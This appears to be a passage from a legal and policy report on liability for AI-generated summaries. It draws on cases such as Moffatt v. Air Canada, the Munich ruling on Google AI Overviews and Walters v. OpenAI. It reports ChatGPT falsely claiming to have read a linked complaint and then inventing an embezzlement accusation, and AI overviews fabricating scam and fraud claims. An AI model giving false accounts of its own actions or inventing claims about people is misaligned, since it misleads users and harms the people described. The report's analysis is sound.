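### Accuracy and correction under data protection law

Data protection law already gives the deployer a duty of its own. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for keeping the data accurate and for demonstrating that it does so. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. A supplier that handles the data on the controller's instructions has narrower obligations. Individuals can ask to see their data and to have errors corrected and gaps filled.

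The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A summary that leaves out a caveat could therefore be inaccurate, as could one that changes a date. Accuracy also depends on what the data are supposed to record. An interview summary records what the applicant said, so it can be legally accurate even if it repeats a date the applicant got wrong.

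Regulators have begun to apply these rules to AI output, mostly with other uses in mind. The UK Information Commissioner's Office states in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that the accuracy principle covers personal data an AI system produces as well as data fed into it. It does not require every output to be correct. Many outputs are predictions, such as credit scores, and the regulator wants organisations to label them as statistically informed guesses so that nobody mistakes them for facts. That solution suits a credit score better than an interview summary. A caseworker needs to know what the applicant said and would have little reason to use a summary labelled as a guess.

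European regulators were stricter about chatbots. In its 2024 report, the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce warned that users are likely to take the output as factually accurate whether or not it is. The taskforce concluded that telling users the system can be wrong helps but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The report doesn't bind the UK, and it concerned what OpenAI owes the people its chatbot describes. If the same reasoning applied to a deployer, a warning at the top of each ACS summary would not be enough.

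The three barristers conclude that the Home Office will breach data protection law if ACS misstates personal data, if applicants aren't told it is in use, or if they can't see its output to correct it. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but it applies only where respecting these rights would be likely to prejudice that control, and the barristers can't see how it would. Their second and third claims are more persuasive than the first, which may be too absolute because much could depend on what the department had done to prevent errors and how fast it fixed them.

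The right to correction is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to correct. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used". An applicant with a well-informed lawyer might ask for the summary anyway, but correcting it would not reverse a refusal that relied on it. The applicant would still have to appeal or persuade the department to reconsider.

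### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In 2024, Air Canada was held responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt took the trip and then applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

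Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

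In this report's terms, the policy page was the source record and the chatbot's reply was a distorted restatement of it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether it used a language model. Rivers did not need to know this to decide the case, and did not require Moffatt to investigate the airline's software, which a customer can't do.

The ruling is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it would be hard to apply to an asylum claim. Moffatt read the false statement, relied on it and kept a screenshot. An asylum applicant never sees the summary, and the person who relies on it works for the organisation that produced it. The applicant's remedy is normally to appeal against the refusal, but the appeal is about the claim itself and the summary may never come up.

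An appeal can still expose a bad source. In *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), the news site Bladi.net reports that the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that they could safely return. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. This doesn't show that AI invented it, since people also cite nonexistent documents. A judge can search for a cited document, but would find it much harder to detect a fact left out of a summary that nobody discloses.

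### What a deployer can control

One difficulty with this view is that deployers rely on technology they didn't build. When the Group asked what data had trained the Home Office's tools, the department answered that this was "proprietary information of the organisations who created them". The department can't examine that data. If OpenAI's model tends to confuse two people in a long interview, Home Office staff can't repair the model and would have to work around the problem or ask a supplier to fix it.

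But a deployer can count a model's errors without seeing inside it. The Home Office counted them in the pilot by having specialists read each summary. It could also require references to the transcript, change the model or show applicants the result. It cited cyber security when it refused to publish the prompt, the standing instruction that tells ACS how to summarise, and the barristers found that concern hard to understand. GPT-4o was almost two years old when ACS went live, and the department and its suppliers chose to continue with it. So the technical objection excuses a deployer from explaining why a model made a particular mistake, but it is a weak excuse for not knowing how often mistakes happen, or for using the tool anyway.

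A bigger worry is that public bodies accept the duty in principle but pass it to their staff. Illingworth reports that the Home Office's one mandatory monthly check is of whether caseworkers read all the evidence, and it does not cover the AI summary. If a false summary contributes to a bad decision, the check may show that a caseworker read too little but not that the tool misled them. The department's own quality control would then direct blame to the caseworker, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

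Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. Specialists failed more than a fifth of the sample, so seven is far fewer than the number of bad summaries caseworkers would have received, unless they hardly used the tool. Some may not have noticed the errors. Others may have found them while reading the transcript, decided the case correctly and seen no reason to report them. The low number of reports is therefore not evidence that the tool is reliable.

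In law, however, the applicant doesn't have to pursue the caseworker. Caseworkers decide claims on the Home Office's behalf, so an applicant who contests a decision challenges the department. Its instructions to staff can shift blame internally, but they don't remove its duties to the applicant. So the person harmed can easily identify the deployer, as they can a signer, and this is the main advantage of holding it accountable.

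The advantage is smaller if the deployer also controls all the evidence. Illingworth counts ten freedom of information requests about the tools, five of which the Home Office refused on grounds of cost. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service and the prosecution service have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Outsiders know what they do about ACS largely because two MPs and a campaign group kept asking.

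A small deployer may be willing to disclose everything but know very little about the tool. A ministry can employ specialists to assess the tool's summaries and demand test results before it signs a contract. A GP surgery with a handful of doctors has to accept the supplier's standard terms and whatever accuracy figures come with the product. It can still decide not to buy the tool, or give its doctors time to check the notes. But if the tool starts leaving negations out of the notes after a change of model, the surgery will probably find out from a patient.

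## The view that the company whose system wrote the words answers for them

The main reason for holding the developer accountable is that it can repair the model that drops negations and control whether the model changes again, while the surgery can do neither. By fixing the cause, the developer can prevent the error in every note the system writes afterwards, whereas a doctor who finds an error can correct only that note.

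The developer is also well placed to notice a rare fault. Suppose 1,000 surgeries use the same scribe, each surgery produces 20,000 notes a year, and the scribe reverses a test result once in every 100,000 notes. The scribe then reverses 200 results a year, but the average surgery gets one every five years and will probably put it down to chance. Only someone who collects reports from all the surgeries can see that the product has a fault.

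Another argument is that the system can introduce a claim that no person made. When the NHS scribe wrote that a patient had demyelination, neither the laboratory nor the doctor had reached that conclusion. If the developer doesn't answer for the claim, people who didn't write it will have to. A German court used similar reasoning in May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers.

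### What Google's AI Overview claimed about two publishers

An AI Overview is a generated text that Google places above its ordinary search results, with links to web pages. The claimants before Munich Regional Court I (2026) were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete suggested.

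The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, including luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they had taken out and changing names to avoid identification. A search six days later produced a similar text with a new allegation about bills for phone calls that never happened. Both texts included advice for customers.

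Both also cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and never mentioned the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to that business, so the connection was fabricated, although the allegations had a source.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews carried a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. On 28 May the court granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

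### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, finds the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. German law distinguishes direct interferers, who cause harm by their own conduct, from indirect interferers, who contribute to harm caused by someone else. Courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers. Google argued that it was one too, because it only displayed other people's information automatically and had not adopted it as its own.

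A 2018 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice protects search engines by requiring an operator to act only after somebody notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that an operator has no contact with whoever wrote the pages it lists, so it can't investigate them. It also reasoned that a general duty to check would endanger search engines, without which nobody could make sensible use of the internet.

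The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to an overview. Google could compare its text with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. People can also navigate the internet with a list of links, so the overview is convenient but not essential. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but did not substantiate this. The judges also declined to apply a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, because a suggested search term helps someone form a question, while an overview answers it.

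These distinctions rested on the court's earlier finding that the answer was Google's own statement. The system had used its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. Above all, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The official German text, LG München I (2026), states explicitly that this kind of liability does not depend on fault, so it did not matter whether Google had been careless.

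The judges also worried that the publishers might have no remedy against anyone if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had never written about them.

Google's remaining defence was that sensible users would see the links, realise that the text summarised other people's pages and check it. The judges accepted that users could check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

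The comparison the judges thought feasible tests faithfulness, but their ruling goes further. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the claims true, and that Google had to prove them because they damaged the publishers' reputation. It also held that Google had made the complaints its own by rewording them. On this reasoning, even a faithful summary of a false review could make the company liable.

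### What the ruling leaves open

The decision is provisional. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a law firm's analysis, says that full proceedings would have to re-examine the case unless Google accepted the injunction as final. Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and the firm did not know whether it had done so. In a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, Google disagreed with the ruling and said it planned to appeal. It said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" rather than how overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how to tell the two apart. There appears to be no appeal decision so far.

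The court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. It was willing to consider a duty that starts only with a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Grünecker, suggests that what happens after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. A duty that starts with a complaint suits a public search page, which the person described can check, but it would do little for the subject of a private file.

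The ruling has other limits when applied to altered records. The court awarded no damages. The case concerned the reputation of companies, and a note that wrongly tells one doctor that a patient is ill raises different legal questions. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions "in an unethical manner", because neither overview contained it and readers could at most have inferred it. German law treats an implied claim as a statement only if the reader can hardly avoid inferring it. Someone harmed by an omission would struggle to use this ruling, because the text may contain no sentence to ban.

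### A contrary ruling in Berlin and an earlier one in Hamburg

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), another regional court, took nearly the opposite view of the same product. A perfume distributor wanted to stop Google's AI answers from naming its brands alongside "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate them. The court refused, holding that a reasonably attentive user sees the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google does not steer what the text contains, which depends on what other people have published.

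The legal test was different, since trademark infringement depends on whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two decisions may be compatible. The perfume texts largely kept to what the search results contained, while the Munich overview added new claims. In the firm's view, the further a text goes beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own.

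That rule would be workable for restatements, because the company would answer for what its system had changed or added. But it reconciles the two courts' results better than their reasoning. The Berlin judges thought users would understand the text as a summary of other people's pages even if it did not expressly refer to them, while the Munich judges thought users had no reason to look beyond the text. The Berlin finding that the content depends on what others have published also does not hold when a model writes something nobody has published.

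Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, reasoning that an output results from the model, the prompt, the user and outside sources together. It finds support in the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which does not treat everything a model writes as its provider's own statement. That support is weak, because a transparency code has little reason to decide who is liable for a false statement.

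An earlier order, also preliminary, went against a developer. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot Grok. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Grok had claimed that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaign group. The claim appeared on the social network X under Grok's account, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* records, so xAI could hardly have presented it as a list of search results.

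Rulings outside Germany are mixed. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline responsible for its chatbot without asking who had built it. In the United States, OpenAI defeated a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). US courts have not settled whether Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, covers AI-generated text.

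### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An injunction stops a false statement but doesn't compensate anyone. EU law will soon let people seek compensation from the developer for some injuries. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't bind the UK, so it would not help the patients in the Healthwatch account.

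It names software as a product, whether the software runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the legal text, treat an AI developer as a manufacturer. They also treat a product as newly placed on the market when an update substantially changes it. An AI scribe already on sale could therefore come under the new rules when its supplier replaces the model.

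The recitals add that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer might argue that a false sentence in a note is information too, citing *Krone*, a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice under the old law. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

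The newspaper's advice had nothing to do with how the paper itself worked, but a scribe's purpose is to produce an accurate note, and this difference probably matters. If the software drops "null" while converting speech into a note, a patient can argue that the software malfunctioned and that the false sentence is only the result. This argument seems weaker for a general chatbot that answers a medical question. No court has yet decided either point under the new directive.

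The kind of harm matters as much as the kind of product. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain damage.

| What follows from the altered record | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes the wrong drug and falls ill | Yes, as personal injury, if the patient proves the defect and the causal link |
| A patient wrongly told of a serious disease develops a depressive illness | Probably, because personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health; ordinary distress alone is not enough |
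| The hospital has to repair its corrupted files | No, because the rule on corrupted data excludes data used for professional purposes |
| A traveller loses money after a chatbot misstates a refund policy | No, because financial loss alone does not qualify |
| An asylum claim fails after a summary leaves out a fact | No, because the refusal itself is not a listed kind of damage |
| A false summary ruins a company's reputation | No, because the directive does not protect companies |

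The directive therefore suits medicine much better than courts or ministries, where an altered record usually costs people money, liberty or legal status.

Where it does apply, it removes two of the patient's main difficulties. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that looks likely but would be excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. And the patient can recover the full amount from the developer even if the doctor should have caught the error and may also be liable.

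The hardest issue will be whether the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Hardly anyone expects a summary to be perfect. If a scribe makes fewer dangerous mistakes than doctors typing their own notes, its developer will argue that an occasional reversed result is within what the public can expect. The patient will reply that people are entitled to expect a product not to turn a negative test into a diagnosis. The answer may depend on how the company advertised the product, because a court must consider its presentation, among other things.

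### What the developer can and can't check

Google had both the web pages and the overview to compare, because its system had drawn on the pages to write the overview. The developer of an AI scribe may not have access to either the source or the result. Its software processes the transcript while writing the note, but its staff may never see the recording or the finished note, and patients would have good reason to object if they did. The developer also does not know which details matter to a later reader. For example, an allergy that is irrelevant to a physiotherapist may be vital to an anaesthetist.

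This is a good reason not to expect a developer to vouch for each note, but the developer should still test the product on realistic consultations before release, test it again after a change of model and investigate the faults customers report. It depends on customers for those reports. Home Office caseworkers rarely reported bad summaries, and a supplier that heard as little from its customers could easily believe its product worked well.

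Several companies could often claim that another one wrote the words. The Home Office's interview tool, for example, involves OpenAI, Microsoft, Methods Analytics and the department itself. A change to the tool's standing prompt could change what the summaries leave out. The Munich court could rely on Google's sole control because Google had both built and deployed the AI. The ruling therefore supports holding the deployer accountable almost as well as it supports holding the developer accountable, and it offers little guidance when the two are different companies.

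The directive offers patients more. The company that sells the finished product is liable for its defects, and a company that supplied a defective component is liable too, so a patient can sue either and let them divide the compensation between themselves. The seller is usually the better one to sue first, because it chose the model and marketed the product for medical notes, whereas the model's maker may not know that the product exists. It would also be much harder to prove that a general-purpose model, which can write poems and computer code as well, is itself defective.

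### Whether liability would make summaries less useful

TCI Law warns that Google's safest response would be to program the AI never to write anything negative about a company or person. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a phishing attempt might then get no useful answer. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify.

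The Munich case is evidence against these predictions. After the complaint, Google's overview still mentioned the dubious company but distinguished it from the publisher, which was more helpful than the original text or saying nothing. But this was one search after one complaint, and it does not show that Google could be equally precise about millions of businesses.

A developer of medical scribes that fears liability for naming the wrong drug might have its scribe leave out any drug name that is unclear in the recording. Omitting a drug from the notes can harm a patient as badly as naming the wrong one. The Munich approach would encourage such omissions because it attaches liability to statements. The directive handles them better, since a product that leaves out vital information can also be unsafe. A scribe could instead mark the doubtful word and link it to the recording, which would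 take the doctor a few seconds to check.

TCI Law suggests that Google could take the cheaper step of putting a prominent warning at the top of each overview. Overviews currently end with a line of small grey text about possible mistakes, which the firm doubts would be enough. The judgment does not make clear whether this line was there in January. A more visible warning might answer the court's point that nothing in the overview hinted at unreliability, but the sentence would stay the same and readers would have to check it themselves.

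## The view that the reader must check the source

On this view, an AI summary is a way into a document, like a newspaper report of a trial, and anyone who relies on it for something serious without opening the original has chosen to take a risk. AI companies already warn readers that the text may be wrong, ask them to check it, and often link to the original. A court in the US state of Georgia has accepted a version of this argument.

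Only the reader knows what the summary is for. A developer can't tell whether someone asking about a lawsuit is just curious or about to publish an article, and those uses need very different amounts of checking. The developer also can't realistically vet each answer, because the model writes it on request, within seconds. A reader with the document open can often check a sentence in a minute.

The view also leaves people other than the reader some protection. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that someone libelled by a newspaper that trusted a chatbot can still sue the newspaper. Journalists then have a reason to verify what they print, and AI companies have a reason to warn users and reduce errors.

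### What ChatGPT told Frederick Riehl

The case the article defends, *Walters v. OpenAI*, began with a request for a summary. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued Washington state's attorney general over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the lawsuit and a copy of the complaint, the document that sets out the allegations.

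OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the chat logs. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. In a new conversation, he pasted only the complaint's web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, which was true of the version he was using. When he entered the address again, it claimed to have reviewed the document and described allegations of embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he asked once more whether it could read the link, it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's who had never been the foundation's treasurer.

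Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, and it produced one. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who confirmed that the story was invented. All this took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the claim. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

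In the first conversation the model had a source record to restate, but in the second it had only a link it could not open, so it made up the entire "summary." Riehl could not have detected this from the summary's form.

### The grounds for the ruling

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three separate grounds for the ruling.

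Cason held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's general disclaimers warned of errors, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before. He admitted he knew the output was false. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) notes that the court cited expert testimony that attributed the error partly to Riehl's prompts and his "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings".

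Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false, and he could not.

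Finally, Walters conceded in his deposition that the output did not harm him. He also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

| Reason for ruling for OpenAI | What it depended on | Would it hold for another reader? |
|---|---|---|
| The reader did not believe the claim | Riehl's knowledge of the lawsuit and of Walters | Not if the claim took the reader in |
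| A reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact | General disclaimers, warnings in this chat and Riehl's experience | Only in part, since other readers may have seen just the disclaimers |
| OpenAI was not negligent | Its precautions, and Walters's lack of evidence | Yes, unless the claimant had better evidence |
| OpenAI did not act with actual malice | Nobody there had reason to think this output false | Yes, though only public figures normally have to prove malice |
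| Walters suffered no damage | His own admission | Not if the claim cost somebody work or money |

The court's reasons that support a duty to check are closely tied to Riehl, while those that would apply most easily to other readers concern how careful OpenAI was. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the lawsuit was so weak that the opinion offers limited lessons for other cases.

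The parties even disputed whether Riehl had disbelieved the output. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes him as calling it "very convincing" and testifying that he did not know it was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. Riehl did check the source, as a reader should on this view, but he had the complaint, knew the man it supposedly accused and could telephone the supposed plaintiff. Someone reading the same claim about a stranger would have had far fewer ways to check it.

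### What a warning can do

Throughout both conversations, a warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" appeared below the text box. Because it was there for both the accurate summary and the false one, it could not help Riehl tell them apart, and a reader who took it seriously would have to check everything.

The message that ChatGPT couldn't open links was far more useful, because it was specific and true. But later replies contradicted it, and Riehl testified that they persuaded him the program had internet access. New York University's technology law clinic had urged Cason to consider whether a different design would have prevented the error, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). A chatbot that refused to summarise a page it couldn't open would have prevented it. The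 clinic's approach seems better than either side's, since the developer would be expected to fix avoidable errors but not to pay for every error.

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". Goldman observes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, suing AI companies for defamation is pointless. The Munich court refused to let Google rely on readers' ability to check.

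A Delaware judge left the issue open in July 2026. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him, and kept doing so after he complained. Google cited *Walters* and its own disclaimers. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, and the judge could not weigh the disclaimers without evidence of what users had seen. At this stage a court has to assume that the allegations are true, including a figure of 2.8 million recipients that came from Google's own AI.

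### Section 230 and "information provided by another"

American companies may have a broader defence than disclaimers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helped to create a statement therefore can't describe it as wholly someone else's.

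Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230's protection extends to generative AI. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. The comparison is weak for summaries, because Twitter's algorithm passed on posts without rewriting them. The Court also decided the case under an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230.

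The opposing argument starts from the statute's wording. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the statute covers information from third parties but not new text from an AI company, and notes that no court had explicitly extended it to such text. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, which Spill reposted, the law professor Eugene Volokh similarly thinks Google could be liable for its AI's answers even though it isn't liable for its search results.

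Paraphrases are the awkward case because the wording is the company's but the information may be someone else's. The nearest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal court in California in March 2026. Investors who had fallen for a stock scam alleged that Meta's AI tools had written part of the scam's advertisements. The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired the text, but held that the added language "is still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a claim that alleged only that Meta had amplified advertisements the scammers had made.

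Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 protects AI output that copies material verbatim but not output that is new. That reading would leave every paraphrase unprotected. But the judge also asked whether Meta had contributed materially to what made the advertisements unlawful. On that test, a company that faithfully paraphrased a false accusation might keep its protection, because the accusation came from the source. It would lose that protection if its system had turned a harmless sentence into an accusation.

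The judge in *Bouck* ultimately dismissed the investors' case in June because federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

Two lawsuits by Sergii Grybniak, against Google and X, could test the point about paraphrase more directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities but did not decide the fraud allegations, and he settled without admitting them. X's chatbot, Grok, allegedly told users that both the SEC and a federal court ruling said he had committed securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) considers the part about the SEC true and the part about the court apparently wrong. A reader could open the SEC's press release, see a fraud complaint and a court finding, and still not notice that the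 finding concerned only registration.

So far, AI companies have not relied heavily on Section 230 in the defamation cases. OpenAI's brief in *Walters* does not list it among its cited statutes, and it was not one of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's claim. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that the decision will force websites to fight long and costly lawsuits. The case was not about AI, but an AI company that lost a ruling like the one in *Bouck* would face the same limit on appeals.

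### How often readers open the sources

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

Links that readers hardly ever open are a poor safeguard, even though most searches are for trivial facts that don't need checking, such as the year a film came out. The figures don't show what people do before a serious decision, and professional reviewers may behave quite differently.

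Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that it lost business because of false AI-generated claims on Google. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company that they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The Daily Journal article adds that, by the company's account, the sources Google cited did not contain the false claims, so a customer who followed the links might have discovered the error. Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court.

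If the allegations are true, Wolf River lost the contracts, while the customers who didn't check lost little and may have felt relieved to avoid the company. The most serious weakness in the view is that readers can't accept a risk on behalf of the business, patient or asylum applicant whom the summary describes. They can accept one only for themselves, as Jake Moffatt arguably did with Air Canada's chatbot, though the tribunal found his reliance reasonable.

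### Readers who cannot check

It makes little sense to blame people for not checking an AI's text against its source when they can't see both, or don't know that an AI wrote the text. A GP who receives a hospital letter can't replay the consultation it describes, and nobody can if the hospital has deleted the recording. The GP may not even know that an AI scribe drafted the letter, since a signed letter looks much the same whoever drafted it. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into a file, the warning below the text box isn't copied with it. Asylum applicants can't check the summaries of their interviews because they don't get to see them.

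Readers who do follow a link may reach the wrong source. David Rau, who works in public-sector communication, writes in Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government, authority gets blurred* that AI summaries may credit a county's policy to the state, or repeat old emergency guidance after a local update has replaced it. Suppose a county tells residents to boil their water, while the state's general advice is that tap water is safe. If an AI answer restates the state's advice and links to it, a resident who opens the link will see that the answer matches its source. To discover the error, the resident would have to know that the county had issued its own instructions.

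Sometimes an AI system restates information correctly but names the wrong issuing body. In Route Fifty's *Why government information gets reassigned by AI*, Rau argues that this weakens accountability, because residents use the agency's name to decide where to take questions and complaints. Rau favours a machine-readable registry of official statements as the remedy, but names no incidents and gives no figures. The two articles explain how such errors could arise but give no evidence of how common they are.

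## How often models change what they restate, and why

All four answers depend partly on whether a model's errors follow a pattern. If an AI scribe drops a word at random once in many thousands of notes, only the person checking that note could catch it. If it regularly drops the same kind of word, the developer could find the fault by testing and fix it, and a deployer that kept using the tool would be knowingly accepting the fault.

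For many errors, a developer can predict roughly how often its model will make them but not which files they will affect, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down in a year but not which ones. Anyone who could have lowered the error rate bears some responsibility, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake in a given file. So it matters what causes the errors and who can address each cause.

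### Compression that drops the qualifiers

A summary has less room than its source, so the model has to leave things out. It tends to keep the headline results and drop the conditions attached to them. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on financial documents. They collected 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cut each document to about 4 per cent of its length. Two other models then read each original and its summary separately, and classified the outlook of each as bearish, neutral or bullish.

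Reading a summary instead of the original changed the model's judgement for 31.5 per cent of the filings and 24.9 per cent of the calls. Some of this was noise, because a model doesn't always reach the same judgement when it reads the same document twice. But rereading the originals changed the judgement for only 7.0 per cent of the filings and 5.7 per cent of the calls, so summaries changed it more than four times as often.

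To find out why, the researchers split the documents into single facts and labelled each one as a headline, context or boilerplate. Context meant the caveats, comparisons and offsetting factors a reader needs to interpret a headline. It made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16 to 19 per cent. Lost context explains some of the changes, but probably not most of them.

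A summary can leave out important context even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a company's filing says that sales rose because a rival's factory was closed for a month. If the summary reports only the rise, someone checking it line by line against the filing would find nothing to correct.

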